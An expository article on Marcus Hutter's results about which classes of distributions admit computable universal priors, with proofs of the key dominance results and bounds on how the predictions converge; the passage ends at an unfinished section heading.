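# Hutter's results on the computability and convergence of universal priors

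## Universal priors and the degrees of computability

A universal prior is a single assignment of probabilities that learns to predict any sequence drawn from a large class of probability distributions, even when the source distribution is unknown. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known one in 1964, and his proposal started algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an individual string by the programs that produce it. No program can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly. Marcus Hutter's *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (2003) and its extended version, *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (2005), determine which classes of distributions have a universal prior that is computable at least in some weaker sense. They also examine how reliably the predictions of such priors approach the true probabilities.

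### Prediction from a prior

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) introduces sequence prediction by asking how likely the next bit is to be 0 after the bits 00000000. Hutter holds that all problems of induction take this form. Predicting the weather from past records obviously does, and so does classification, once the items and their labels are written as one long string and the task is to predict the next label.

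A prior ρ gives every finite string x a number ρ(x), the probability that the sequence begins with x. Predictions follow by division. After x, the probability that the symbol a comes next is

ρ(a | x) = ρ(xa) / ρ(x).

If a prior gives 0.030 to the string 0110 and 0.024 to the string 01101, then a predictor that uses this prior and has seen 0110 should expect the next bit to be 1 with probability 0.024/0.030 = 0.8. The predictor needs no separate rule for learning, because ratios like this one already determine how its predictions change with experience.

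An ordinary probability distribution ρ over infinite binary sequences gives the empty string, with which every sequence begins, probability 1. It also satisfies ρ(x) = ρ(x0) + ρ(x1) for every string x, since a sequence that begins with x must continue with 0 or 1. A function with both properties is a *measure*. A *semimeasure* need only give the empty string at most 1 and satisfy ρ(x) ≥ ρ(x0) + ρ(x1), so the two continuations of x may have less total probability than x.

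### Solomonoff's prior and the universal mixture

Solomonoff's prior M leaks probability in this way, and the leak comes from its definition. Take a universal monotone machine, a computer that can simulate any other, reads its program from a one-way input tape and never erases what it has written on its output tape. Flip a fair coin for each bit of the input. M(x) is the probability that the output starts with x. A program p of length ℓ(p) turns up at the head of the tape with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

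M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs for x: those that make the machine print x, perhaps with more after it, and that have no superfluous bits at the end. Every program that fits the data contributes, but a program ten bits longer than another contributes only 1/1024 as much. Hutter connects these two features with Epicurus, who advised keeping all the theories consistent with the observations, and with Occam's preference for the simplest.

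Some programs print x and then either halt or run forever without printing more. They add to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x0) + M(x1) < M(x), and M is only a semimeasure. Neth explains that the missing probability can be taken literally, as the chance that the string ends after x. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this reading with one that treats the loss as a defect of the predictor. No algorithm can determine which programs compute measures, so the faulty programs can't simply be removed. Solomonoff instead rescaled the values at each step so that those for x0 and x1 sum to the value for x. The result, M_norm, is a measure, but it is harder to compute than M.

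A different construction leads to nearly the same prior. It uses the Kolmogorov complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string. For a distribution ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν, in whatever sense of "computes" applies. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that none is the beginning of another, and this keeps the sum of all the weights 2^(−K(ν)) at or below 1. Now let ν range over all the semimeasures whose values a program can approach from below, and define the mixture

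ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x).

Each extra bit in the description of a hypothesis halves its weight. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) links these semimeasures to M: every monotone machine fed with random bits yields one of them, and each of them arises from some machine, up to a bounded factor. On a universal machine, the first coin flips in effect select another machine to simulate, and the remaining flips become its input. M and ξ therefore agree to within a constant factor. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) proves the stronger result that the coin-flip and mixture constructions define exactly the same class of priors.

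The mixture form has one great convenience: it works for any countable class of distributions and any positive weights w_ν that sum to at most 1. It also makes plain the property on which Hutter's results depend. A prior ρ *dominates* ν if some constant w above 0 gives ρ(x) ≥ w·ν(x) for every string x, however long. Every mixture dominates every member of its class, because the sum has no negative terms and one of its terms is w_ν·ν(x):

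ξ(x) ≥ w_ν · ν(x).

A prior is *universal* for a class if it dominates all the members.

In a class containing only a fair coin and a two-headed coin, each with weight ½, the mixture ξ gives heads a probability of 0.75 before the first toss. Ten heads in a row have probability 1/1024 under the fair coin and 1 under the two-headed one, so ξ then gives another head a probability of ξ(eleven heads)/ξ(ten heads), or about 0.9995. A single tail would have permanently reduced the two-headed coin's term in the mixture to zero. Dominance means that ξ always gives the whole record at least half the probability that the true coin gives it, however many tosses there are. With Solomonoff's weights the corresponding factor is 2^(−K(ν)), which limits the total loss relative to the true ν to K(ν) bits over the entire future, and this fixed bound makes the predictions converge.

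### Four levels of computability

M is uncomputable, but that label is imprecise. A program that runs forever may still approach a value that no program can compute exactly, and what its user can learn along the way varies considerably. Hutter distinguishes four levels of computability for a function f, from strictest to loosest.

| Level | Definition | What the user gets | Later names |
|---|---|---|---|
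| Recursive | f(x) is the quotient of two whole numbers that halting programs compute | The exact value | Finitely computable |
| Estimable | Programs approach f(x) from below and from above | A value with an error bar as small as the user likes | Computable |
| Enumerable | A program's outputs never decrease and tend to f(x) | A lower bound, which improves at an unknown rate | Lower semicomputable |
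| Approximable | A program's outputs tend to f(x) | A current guess, with no error bar | Limit computable, anytime computable |

The top two levels, recursive and estimable, differ little in practice. If a coin lands heads with probability 1/√2, that probability is estimable because a program can compute it to any requested number of digits, but it is not recursive because no fraction equals 1/√2. A program can compute an estimable function to within any chosen error by running the approximations from below and above together until the gap between them is small enough. Hutter distinguishes the two levels partly because some earlier theorems covered only the recursive case.

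M is enumerable, which means that an algorithm can approximate it from below. The algorithm runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total when the output of a program p is found to begin with x. The total never falls and converges to M(x), but we can't tell how close it is at any given step, because a program that has not yet printed x may still do so. Hutter calls K co-enumerable because it can be approximated from above, by searching for short programs and lowering the estimate of K(x) whenever the search finds a shorter one.

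Predicting with M is harder than evaluating M. A prediction divides one value of M by another, and both are approximated from below. As the approximations rise, their quotient can move in either direction, so the user has neither a lower nor an upper bound on its final value. The prediction is therefore only approximable. M_norm is not enumerable for the same reason, since rescaling M introduces quotients.

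A measure is enumerable if and only if it is estimable. Its values on all strings of a given length sum to 1, so subtracting lower bounds for all but one of them from 1 gives an upper bound for the remaining value. This method fails for semimeasures, because their values may sum to less than 1 by an unknown amount. Hutter therefore works with seven classes, four of semimeasures and three of measures.

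A *halting oracle* is an imagined black box that determines whether any given program eventually halts, which no actual program can do in every case. Hutter uses it to simplify the treatment of the approximable functions, the weakest class on the scale, because they are exactly the functions that become estimable once the oracle is available.

Suppose a program's guesses converge to f(x). We can use the halting oracle to compute f(x) to within ε. For a candidate value y and a time m, consider a second program that searches for a guess made after time m that differs from y by at least ε, and halts if it finds one. If the oracle shows that this program never halts, then every guess after time m is within ε of y, and so is f(x). If the program does halt, we try another pair of y and m. Some pair must work because the guesses converge.

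Conversely, a program that uses the oracle can use provisional answers instead. These are "halts" for every program that has halted within t steps and "does not halt" for the rest. Some answers change as t grows, but any one computation uses only finitely many of them, and from some t onward all of those are right. The outputs therefore settle within the requested precision. So if the proof of a theorem about estimable priors still works when every program has access to the oracle, the theorem also holds for approximable priors.

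### Hutter's question

Dominance is useful to a forecaster only if the true distribution belongs to the class. A larger class makes that assumption safer, and a mixture exists for any countable class. But the mixture must dominate every member, including the intractable ones, so enlarging the class can make the mixture harder to compute. Hutter asks whether the mixture over a given class is still computable in any of the senses above. He considers this the property that matters for prediction, since a mixture without it falls outside constructive mathematics. He considers it unimportant by itself whether the mixture also belongs to the class, as ξ does for the enumerable semimeasures.

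No estimable semimeasure dominates all the recursive measures, so a forecaster who narrows the class from the enumerable semimeasures to the recursive measures still does not get a universal prior with a known error bound. Among the larger classes, the approximable measures have no universal prior that is even approximable. The enumerable semimeasures are therefore the largest of the seven classes with a universal prior that is computable in any sense.

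The difficulty is older than Hutter's papers. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents Solomonoff's approach as an attempt to meet two demands on a universal predictor, in essence that it should handle every computable source and that it should itself be computable. Hilary Putnam had already pointed out the conflict between these demands in his critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Hutter was responding more immediately to Jürgen Schmidhuber's generalizations of Solomonoff's prior, which went beyond the enumerable. Since then, *an anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* has constructed an approximable mixture of all the computable measures, contrary to a conjecture of Hutter and Muchnik.

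The answer also bears on AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI acts on its environment and receives observations and rewards. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) explains that AIXI uses a mixture over environments, analogous to the mixture of distributions over sequences in Solomonoff's prior, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under that mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the mixture over environments is enumerable but the agent is not.

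### The two papers

Hutter published the first paper in the proceedings of the 2003 conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory in Sapporo. In its report version, dated May 2003, he examined whether, for each pair of the seven classes, one class contains a prior that is universal for the other. He reduced these 49 questions to four basic cases. Leonid Levin and Solomonoff had already settled the two positive cases. The two negative ones were new, although Levin had mentioned a version of one, and a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi had given partial proofs that contained errors or applied only to infinite alphabets. Hutter also stated the convergence theorems in the report version, but deferred all the proofs to a later publication.

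Hutter finished the extended version in March 2005, and *Theoretical Computer Science* printed it in November 2006. It contains proofs of the new results, both for priors on strings and for the simpler case of priors on the natural numbers, where the ideas are easier to see. The proofs use the halting oracle to derive one negative result from the other. For Levin's positive result, Hutter refers to the textbook. The extended version adds a bound on M's total error for sequences that a program can compute, such as the digits of π, and a worked example of a regular sequence on which a mixture's predictions fail to converge.

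Li and Vitányi had argued that M's predictions converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence, meaning every sequence that passes all effective tests of randomness for the true distribution. In 2003 Hutter objected that a step in their argument lacked a proof and "may indeed be wrong". By 2005 he and Muchnik had found that the step was wrong in general, and the extended version still lists convergence on all such sequences as an open question.

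## Which classes of distributions have a computable universal prior

Hutter's seven classes are the recursive, estimable, enumerable and approximable semimeasures, and the recursive, estimable and approximable measures. Enumerable measures need no class of their own, since they coincide with the estimable ones. For every ordered pair of classes, Hutter asks whether the first contains a prior that dominates every member of the second. The answer is yes for 15 of the 49 pairs and no for 34, and four results settle them all:

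- (i) Some enumerable semimeasure dominates all enumerable semimeasures.
- (ii) Some approximable measure dominates all enumerable semimeasures.
- (iii) No estimable semimeasure dominates all recursive measures.
- (iv) No approximable semimeasure dominates all approximable measures.

Hutter credits (i) to Levin and (ii) to Solomonoff, while (iv) is his own. Zvonkin and Levin remarked without proof in *The Complexity of Finite Objects* (1970) that no computable measure dominates all the others, which is a version of (iii). Hutter cites them for the corresponding statement about estimable semimeasures. The version he proves is stronger than either statement, because he allows the prior to be a semimeasure and requires it to dominate only the recursive measures.

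### From four results to 49 answers

A prior that belongs to one class and dominates another also belongs to every class containing the first and dominates every class contained in the second. Levin's prior dominates the enumerable semimeasures, which include the recursive and estimable semimeasures and the recursive and estimable measures, so it dominates five of the seven classes. Levin's prior is also approximable, because every enumerable function is, and this gives five more positive answers. The last five positive answers come from Solomonoff's measure.

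Negative results carry over in the opposite directions. If no prior in a class succeeds for a given target, then none in a smaller class does, and none in the original class succeeds for a larger target. Result (iii) therefore rules out priors from four classes for all seven targets, because every target contains the recursive measures. Result (iv) rules out priors from all seven classes for the two approximable targets. The two results cover 28 and 14 pairs, with eight in common, so together they rule out 28 + 14 − 8 = 34 pairs.

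| Class that supplies the prior | Target: recursive, estimable or enumerable (5 classes) | Target: approximable (2 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive or estimable, semimeasures or measures (4 classes) | No: 20 pairs (iii) | No: 8 pairs (iii, iv) |
| Enumerable semimeasures | Yes: 5 pairs (i) | No: 2 pairs (iv) |
| Approximable semimeasures | Yes: 5 pairs (i) | No: 2 pairs (iv) |
| Approximable measures | Yes: 5 pairs (ii) | No: 2 pairs (iv) |

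Just two priors, M and its normalized version, account for all fifteen positive answers.

### Levin's enumerable prior

The mixture over all enumerable semimeasures dominates each of them by construction. Levin had to show that a program can approximate this mixture from below, which requires that the program can list the semimeasures in the mixture.

Sterkenburg uses functions on whole numbers to explain the difficulty. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that have a value for every number, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be such a function, but it would differ from each fₙ at n, so it would be missing from the list. Therefore no program can produce this list. If the functions may be undefined for some numbers, a program can list them all by going through every possible program. The argument then fails because g(n) has no value where fₙ(n)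 has none, so g may well be on the list.

The same method works for semimeasures. The listing program runs through all programs and treats the outputs of each as rising lower bounds on the probabilities of strings. It accepts new bounds only when the accepted values still form a semimeasure. If a program's outputs never fit again, the accepted values stay where they are and still define an enumerable semimeasure. Every enumerable semimeasure appears on the list, usually many times, and the repetitions only add to its weight. The method fails for measures because values that stopped rising too early would sum to less than 1, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that has produced no output for a while will eventually supply the missing probability.

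*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states Levin's theorem in current terms and lets M stand for any universal semimeasure of this kind, without starting from a particular machine. Zvonkin and Levin regarded their universal prior as a formal counterpart of "a priori probability", the distribution to assume when nothing is known about a sequence, but acknowledged that its uncomputability was an obstacle to using it as a foundation for statistics. Sterkenburg doubts that the class has much independent appeal. He sees semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity, accepted in order to use a notion of computability weak enough to permit universal elements.

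### Normalizing the prior

Levin's prior leaks probability. Solomonoff's normalization, from 1978, shares out the leak between the two continuations of each string in proportion to the probability they already have:

ξ_norm(x₁…xₙ) = ∏ₜ ξ(x₁…xₜ) / [ξ(x₁…xₜ₋₁0) + ξ(x₁…xₜ₋₁1)],

where the product runs over t from 1 to n. Each factor is the share of the symbol xₜ in the combined probability of the two continuations, so the factors for 0 and 1 sum to 1 and the result is a measure.

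The prior in the earlier example gives 0110 probability 0.030 and 01101 probability 0.024, so it predicts a 1 with probability 0.8. If it gives 01100 probability 0.004, the remaining 0.002 goes to neither continuation, and normalization raises the prediction to 0.024/0.028, about 0.857. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that normalization preserves the ratio between the probabilities of the two continuations, which here is six to one.

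Normalization never lowers a probability, so ξ_norm dominates everything that ξ dominates. Each denominator in the product that defines ξ_norm is at most ξ(x₁…xₜ₋₁). Replacing every denominator with this bound cannot increase the product, and neighbouring factors then cancel to leave ξ(x₁…xₙ) divided by the value of ξ for the empty string. That value is at most 1, so ξ_norm(x) ≥ ξ(x) for every string x.

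Taking quotients does not preserve enumerability, because a quotient of rising lower bounds can fall as well as rise. In the example, a program might at some stage find lower bounds of 0.020 for the continuation with 1 and 0.001 for the continuation with 0. Its estimate of the probability of 1 would then be about 0.952, above the final value of 0.857.

Neither ξ_norm nor any other universal measure is enumerable. Every enumerable measure is estimable, so an enumerable universal measure would be an estimable prior that dominates all recursive measures, and by result (iii) no such prior exists. A forecaster who wants a universal prior that is a measure, not just a semimeasure, must therefore give up the guaranteed lower bounds that M provides.

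### The argument against estimable priors

Hutter first proves (iii) for distributions on the positive whole numbers. Let P be any recursive semimeasure on them, and divide the numbers into chunks: 1, then 2 and 3, then 4 to 7, and so on. The nth chunk runs from 2^(n−1) to 2^n − 1 and contains 2^(n−1) numbers. Let xₙ be the number in this chunk to which P gives the smallest probability, and define a new distribution Q by

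Q(xₙ) = 1 / (n(n+1)),

with Q equal to zero on all other numbers. Since 1/(n(n+1)) = 1/n − 1/(n+1), the probabilities sum to exactly 1, so Q is a measure. It is also recursive, because a program can compute P exactly on all the numbers in a chunk and compare the results.

The 2^(n−1) probabilities in the nth chunk sum to at most 1, so the smallest of them, P(xₙ), is at most 1/2^(n−1). In the twentieth chunk, P(x₂₀) is at most 1/524,288, while Q(x₂₀) is 1/420, which is more than 1,200 times as large. By the thirtieth chunk, the factor exceeds 577,000. It grows without limit, so no constant w > 0 satisfies P(x) ≥ w·Q(x) for all x, and P does not dominate Q.

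This argument depends on exact comparisons. A program that can only approximate two equal probabilities can never confirm that they are equal. Hutter therefore reduces the estimable case to the recursive one. Suppose an estimable semimeasure S dominated all recursive measures. For each x, a program computes an estimate of S(x) with an error below ε. If the estimate is larger than 2ε, the program sets P(x) to half the estimate. Otherwise it halves ε and tries again. The search always ends because S dominates the recursive measure 1/(x(x+1)), so S(x) is positive for every x. Then P(x) ≤ S(x) ≤ 3P(x), so P is a recursive semimeasure that dominates everything S dominates, which the chunk argument has already ruled out.

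For priors on sequences, Hutter gives a more direct proof. It starts with any estimable prior μ and builds a sequence one symbol at a time. Each step estimates the probabilities of 0 and 1 under μ to within ε and adds the symbol with the smaller estimate. The true probabilities sum to at most 1, so the chosen symbol's is at most ½ + ε. (Hutter's 2005 text has argmax at this step, which would select the larger estimate, but the inequality that follows requires argmin.) The probability of the first n symbols under μ is therefore at most (½ + ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1, the first 50 symbols have probability at most 0.6^50, or about 8 × 10⁻¹².

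Because μ is estimable, a program can compute the sequence, so the measure ρ that gives this sequence probability 1 is recursive. To dominate ρ, μ would have to give every beginning of the sequence at least some fixed probability w above 0, but the probabilities it actually gives them fall below any such w. Leike and Hutter use the same construction to show that M is not estimable. They assume that a program can compare M's predictions exactly with ½, which gives the slightly tighter bound 2⁻ⁿ.

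The sequence proof shows both that μ lacks dominance and that it predicts the sequence badly. Dominance guarantees good predictions, but a prior without it might still predict well, and the chunk argument does not rule this out. At every step of the sequence, μ gives the symbol that comes next a probability of at most 0.6, even though a short program generates the whole sequence and could predict each symbol with certainty.

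Sterkenburg traces this argument to Putnam, whose 1963 proof was more complicated, and measures the predictor's error by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual symbol. With ε = 0.1, μ loses at least 0.74 bits per symbol, so its total loss grows without bound, while a predictor that follows the rule loses nothing. Averaging μ with ρ adds this sequence to the prior. The new prior is still estimable and learns the sequence, but the same construction then produces another sequence on which the new prior fails.

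### The same argument with a halting oracle

This argument does not apply to M because no program can carry out the construction it requires. To find the less likely symbol, a program must compute M's predictions to within a fixed error, but it can only approximate them without a bound on the error. A halting oracle provides this bound. The approximable functions are exactly those that are estimable with a halting oracle, so Hutter can derive (iv) from (iii).

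The proof is the same as that of (iii), except that programs now have the oracle. Let μ be any approximable semimeasure. A program with the oracle can estimate the predictions of μ to within 0.1, so it can always choose the symbol with the smaller estimate. The probability of the first n symbols under μ is again at most 0.6ⁿ. The measure that gives the resulting sequence probability 1 is estimable with the oracle, which makes it approximable without one. So μ does not dominate every approximable measure, and since μ was arbitrary, no approximable prior is universal for the approximable measures.

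M is also approximable, so there is a sequence on which M never gives the next symbol a probability above 0.6. This is consistent with M's universality, because M dominates only enumerable measures. The measure that produces the sequence is approximable but not enumerable, because a program without the oracle can only guess the sequence's symbols and revise its guesses.

Hutter had found a direct proof of (iv), without the oracle, several years earlier. He emailed it after a discussion in Munich on 2 August 2000, and Schmidhuber printed it in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). It follows the chunk argument, but P can only be approximated by a series of guesses. The least likely number in a chunk may change as the guesses change, and Q would never settle if the choice kept switching. Hutter therefore keeps the old choice until the relevant values have changed by a factor of two,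 a step the oracle proof doesn't need. The guesses converge to a positive number, so eventually they change by less than that and the choice stays fixed.

Stronger oracles do not make a universal predictor possible. Sterkenburg notes that the diagonal argument also works at every higher level of computability, because the program that constructs a sequence on which the predictor fails can use any oracle the predictor can.

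### Beyond the enumerable semimeasures

Among the seven classes Hutter considers, the enumerable semimeasures are the largest with an approximable universal prior. Hutter states that some larger classes outside the seven also have approximable universal priors, but that there is no largest such class.

He gives no proof of the second claim, but it follows from (iv). Suppose there were a largest class that an approximable prior can dominate, and let ρ be an approximable prior that dominates it. By (iv), there is an approximable measure ν that ρ does not dominate, so ν lies outside the class. The average of ρ and ν is approximable and dominates both ν and the class. Adding ν to the class therefore gives a larger class that an approximable prior dominates, which contradicts the assumption.

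Adding one measure at a time produces rather arbitrary classes, so Hutter asks for a "natural" larger class and points to one that Schmidhuber had discovered, the cumulatively enumerable semimeasures. For each string x, the definition takes the total probability of x and all later strings of the same length in alphabetical order, plus any probability that leaks from shorter strings later in the order. A semimeasure belongs to the class if a program can approximate all these totals from below. If nothing leaks, the total for 01 is μ(01) + μ(10) + μ(11) and the total for 10 is μ(10) + μ(11), so their difference is μ(01). An individual probability is thus the difference of two enumerable numbers, which makes it approximable but not necessarily enumerable. Every enumerable semimeasure belongs to the class, because sums of enumerable numbers are enumerable.

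Schmidhuber showed that this class contains its own universal element. As in Levin's proof, a program lists the members of the class, corrects any outputs that fall outside it, and mixes the results. The universal element can also be described using a machine that runs on random bits. Unlike the monotone machine behind M, which cannot change a symbol it has printed, Schmidhuber's machine may revise its output as long as the new version does not come earlier in alphabetical order. Up to a constant factor, the universal cumulatively enumerable semimeasure gives x the probability that this machine produces an output starting with x.

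This limited freedom to revise makes some sequences far easier to describe. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a universal machine fed coin flips eventually halts. A program can approximate Ω from below, just as it can M, but no program can determine when the first n binary digits are final. A monotone machine therefore needs a program of about n bits to print them. On Schmidhuber's machine, a program whose length grows only like the logarithm of n is enough, because the rising approximations never move the output backwards. Schmidhuber uses such differences to show that the ratio of the new universal prior to M is unbounded. M therefore doesn't dominate this larger class, although it dominates the enumerable semimeasures.

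Schmidhuber adds that the objects whose probability rises sharply under the new prior are exactly those that take immense time to compute. The time needed to compute the first n digits of Ω grows faster than any recursive function of n.

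## How fast the predictions converge, and where they can fail

Dominance constrains the probabilities that a mixture ξ assigns to whole strings. Hutter uses this to bound how far ξ's individual predictions differ from those of the true distribution μ. The bound holds for any mixture, computable or not, as long as μ is a measure in the class.

### A bound on the total error

After a string x, the distance between the two predictions is

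h = Σ (√ξ(a | x) − √μ(a | x))²,

where the sum runs over the possible next symbols a. This is the squared Hellinger distance, and it is zero when the predictions agree. If μ gives 0 and 1 probability ½ each while ξ gives them 0.4 and 0.6, h is about 0.01. Let hₜ be the distance at step t, w the weight of μ in the mixture, and E the average over sequences drawn from μ. Then

E[h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …] ≤ ln(1/w).

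The proof first replaces h with the relative entropy d = Σ μ(a | x) · ln[μ(a | x)/ξ(a | x)], which is never smaller. Since ln s ≤ s − 1 for every positive s, setting s = √(ξ/μ) gives ln(μ/ξ) ≥ 2 − 2√(ξ/μ). Multiplying by μ and summing over the symbols gives d ≥ 2 − 2Σ√(μξ). Expanding the square in h gives Σμ + Σξ − 2Σ√(μξ). Each set of probabilities sums to at most 1, so this is at most 2 − 2Σ√(μξ), and therefore h ≤ d.

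Relative entropies are easy to add up. By the chain rule, the probabilities of the successive symbols multiply to the probability of the whole string, so the logarithms of the ratios μ/ξ at each step sum to

ln[μ(x₁…xₙ)/ξ(x₁…xₙ)].

The expected total of the relative entropies over the first n symbols is the average of ln(μ(x₁…xₙ)/ξ(x₁…xₙ)) under μ. Because ξ dominates μ, ξ(x₁…xₙ) is at least w·μ(x₁…xₙ), so this logarithm never exceeds ln(1/w). The bound does not depend on n, so it also holds for the infinite sum.

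If the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, Solomonoff's weights give w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the expected total is at most 100 · ln 2, or about 69. Each step with a distance of 0.01 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 6,900.

An expected value alone would still allow a very large total on a few sequences. Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, proved that the total exceeds ln(1/w) + c with probability at most e^(−c/2). With c = 20, the chance of 8,900 or more steps at distance 0.01 is at most about 1 in 22,000. The expected value alone shows only that this chance is below 78%.

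The proof adapts a construction by Vovk and introduces a third forecaster, R, which gives each next symbol a probability proportional to √(μξ). These square roots sum to at most 1 − h/2, and hence at most e^(−h/2), so dividing by the sum raises R's probabilities by at least a factor of e^(h/2) at every step. Over a whole string, dominance then makes R's probability at least √w · μ(x₁…xₙ) · e^(H/2), where H is the total distance so far. R's probabilities for all strings of length n sum to 1, so the average of e^(H/2) under μ is at most 1/√w. A positive quantity can't often be far above its average, so the bound on the probability of a large H shrinks exponentially as H grows.

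### When the errors occur

The bound limits the number of large errors but not their timing. A predictor could do well for a million steps and then make a large error. Hutter therefore rejects the claim in Li and Vitányi's textbook that M's expected squared error falls faster than 1/t. That would follow if the error decreased steadily, but nothing guarantees this. His counterexample is a series whose terms equal 1/√t when t is a cube and zero otherwise. The sum is finite, about 2.6, but the millionth term (t = 100³) is 0.001, a thousand times 1/t, and this ratio keeps growing at later cubes.

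*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states the remaining guarantee as a sample size. For a source with a program of s bits, the predictions are accurate to within ε on most steps once the number of observations is well above s/ε².

The bound also depends on the complexity of the whole source, even if the forecaster needs to predict only part of the sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, use the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but a realistic distribution over films is extremely complex, and the bound includes the complexity of both. Hutter had asked whether M's errors decrease rapidly on only the bits that a computable pattern determines, for instance when every second bit repeats the one before. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that these errors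 tend to zero, but gave no rate.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov found that for some patterns the total error has no bound. On certain strings of length n, it grows at least in proportion to log n/(log log n)². The sum of the squared errors stays bounded, although the bound they give is exponential in the length of the program for the pattern. For classification rules that run within a fixed computable time limit, the bound is only polynomial in the length of the rule. All these results concern normalized predictions. Without normalization, the predicted probabilities for the next bit can sum to less than 1, which can keep the prediction of a repeated bit from approaching 1.

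### Ratios, and symbols that never come

Two small probabilities can differ by very little and still have a ratio far from 1. Hutter shows that, for the symbols that actually occur, the ratio ξ/μ also converges to 1, because the expected sum of (√(ξ/μ) − 1)² along the sequence is also at most ln(1/w). Averaging over the next symbol multiplies each term by μ, and μ(√(ξ/μ) − 1)² equals (√ξ − √μ)², a term of h. Péter Gács had already proved that the ratio tends to 1 with probability 1, and Hutter adds the bound on the expected sum.

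For symbols that do not occur, the ratio of the mixture's probability to the true probability can diverge. For example, suppose the class contains two distributions with equal initial weights. At step t, the true one, μ₁, gives a 1 with probability ½t⁻³, and the other, μ₂, gives it with probability ½t⁻². The sequence consisting only of zeros has probability 0.450 under μ₁ and 0.358 under μ₂, so μ₂ keeps about 44% of the weight after a long run of zeros. The mixture's probability of a 1 therefore falls like t⁻², and its ratio to the true probability grows like 0.44t. At step 1,000, the mixture overestimates the probability of a 1 by a factor of more than 440, although both probabilities are below one in a million.

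Hutter and Muchnik show that, after n − 1 zeros, M's probability of a 1 is 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor. K(n) is at most about 2 log n, so this probability falls no faster than n⁻², and its ratio to μ₁'s probability again grows at least in proportion to n. The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee accurate odds for rare events that have not yet happened.

### Individual random sequences

Convergence with probability 1 permits exceptions, provided that together they have probability zero. Under a fair coin, every single infinite sequence has probability zero, so the theorem does not settle what happens on any particular one. Martin-Löf randomness offers a way to ask for more. By Levin's characterization, a sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ exactly when some constant c satisfies

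M(x₁…xₙ) ≤ c · μ(x₁…xₙ) for every n.

On a random sequence, the probability that any of M's hypotheses assigns to the data never exceeds the true probability by more than a constant factor. The set of random sequences has probability 1, and so does the set of sequences on which M's predictions converge, but the two sets need not be the same.

The step that Hutter questioned in Li and Vitányi's convergence proof concerns the ratio M(x₁…xₙ)/μ(x₁…xₙ). If this ratio approaches a positive limit, the factor by which it changes at each step must approach 1. That factor is M's prediction for the new symbol divided by μ's. But randomness only keeps the ratio below c, and a bounded ratio can oscillate forever. A theorem by Joseph Doob shows that the limit exists with probability 1, which again doesn't guarantee that it exists for a given random sequence. Hutter described the problem in *An Open Problem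 Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability* (2003) and offered 128 euros for a solution.

Vovk showed in 1987 that if a sequence is random for each of two estimable distributions, their predictions along it converge to each other. Every sequence is random for M, since M stays within a constant factor of itself, so the theorem would settle the matter if M were estimable, but it is not. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, later characterized Martin-Löf randomness by the merging of predictions, with a finite total relative entropy. Their theorem covers computable measures, so it does not apply to M either.

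### Randomness relative to a mixture

Hutter generalizes Martin-Löf randomness to find out whether dominance could close the gap. A sequence is *μ/ξ-random* if ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≤ c · μ(x₁…xₙ) for some constant c and every n. When ξ is the mixture over all enumerable semimeasures, this is Martin-Löf randomness. A mixture over a smaller class detects fewer patterns, so a very regular sequence can count as random.

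Suppose ξ is the equal-weight mixture of two coins that land 1 with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. In the sequence 010101…, each pair 01 has probability 3/16 under either coin, so after any number of complete pairs both coins and ξ give the string the same probability. In the middle of a pair, ξ's probability is at most twice either coin's. The sequence is therefore μ/ξ-random whichever coin is the true distribution μ.

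On the sequence 010101…, the predictions of the mixture ξ never converge to those of the true coin. After each complete pair, the two coins have equal weight, so ξ gives the next 0 probability 1/2. That 0 raises the first coin's weight to 3/4, so ξ gives the next 1 probability (3/4)(1/4) + (1/4)(3/4) = 3/8. The 1 makes the weights equal again, and the cycle repeats. The true coin always gives 0 and 1 probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 if it is the first coin, or 1/4 and 3/4 if it is the second.

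Adding a fair coin to the class means the sequence is no longer μ/ξ-random for the biased coins. The fair coin gives each pair probability 1/4 instead of 3/16, so after 50 pairs its probability for the string is about 1.8 million times that of either biased coin. But the new class still has gaps, such as the one between 1/4 and 1/2, so convergence can still fail on other sequences.

More generally, Hutter proves that if the biases in a countable class of coins are dense, as the fractions between 0 and 1 are, then ξ converges to μ on every μ/ξ-random sequence. If the class has a gap between two neighbouring biases strictly between 0 and 1, convergence fails on some μ/ξ-random sequence. The counterexample keeps its proportion of 1s very close to the point in the gap where both neighbours fit equally well. In a dense class, some other coin would fit this sequence better and eventually gain an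 unlimited advantage over the true one.

The mixture ξ dominates every member in both kinds of class, but only the dense classes guarantee convergence on all μ/ξ-random sequences. A proof that M converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence would therefore have to use a property of the enumerable semimeasures besides dominance. Hutter suggested that these semimeasures might be dense in some suitable sense.

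### A universal prior that fails

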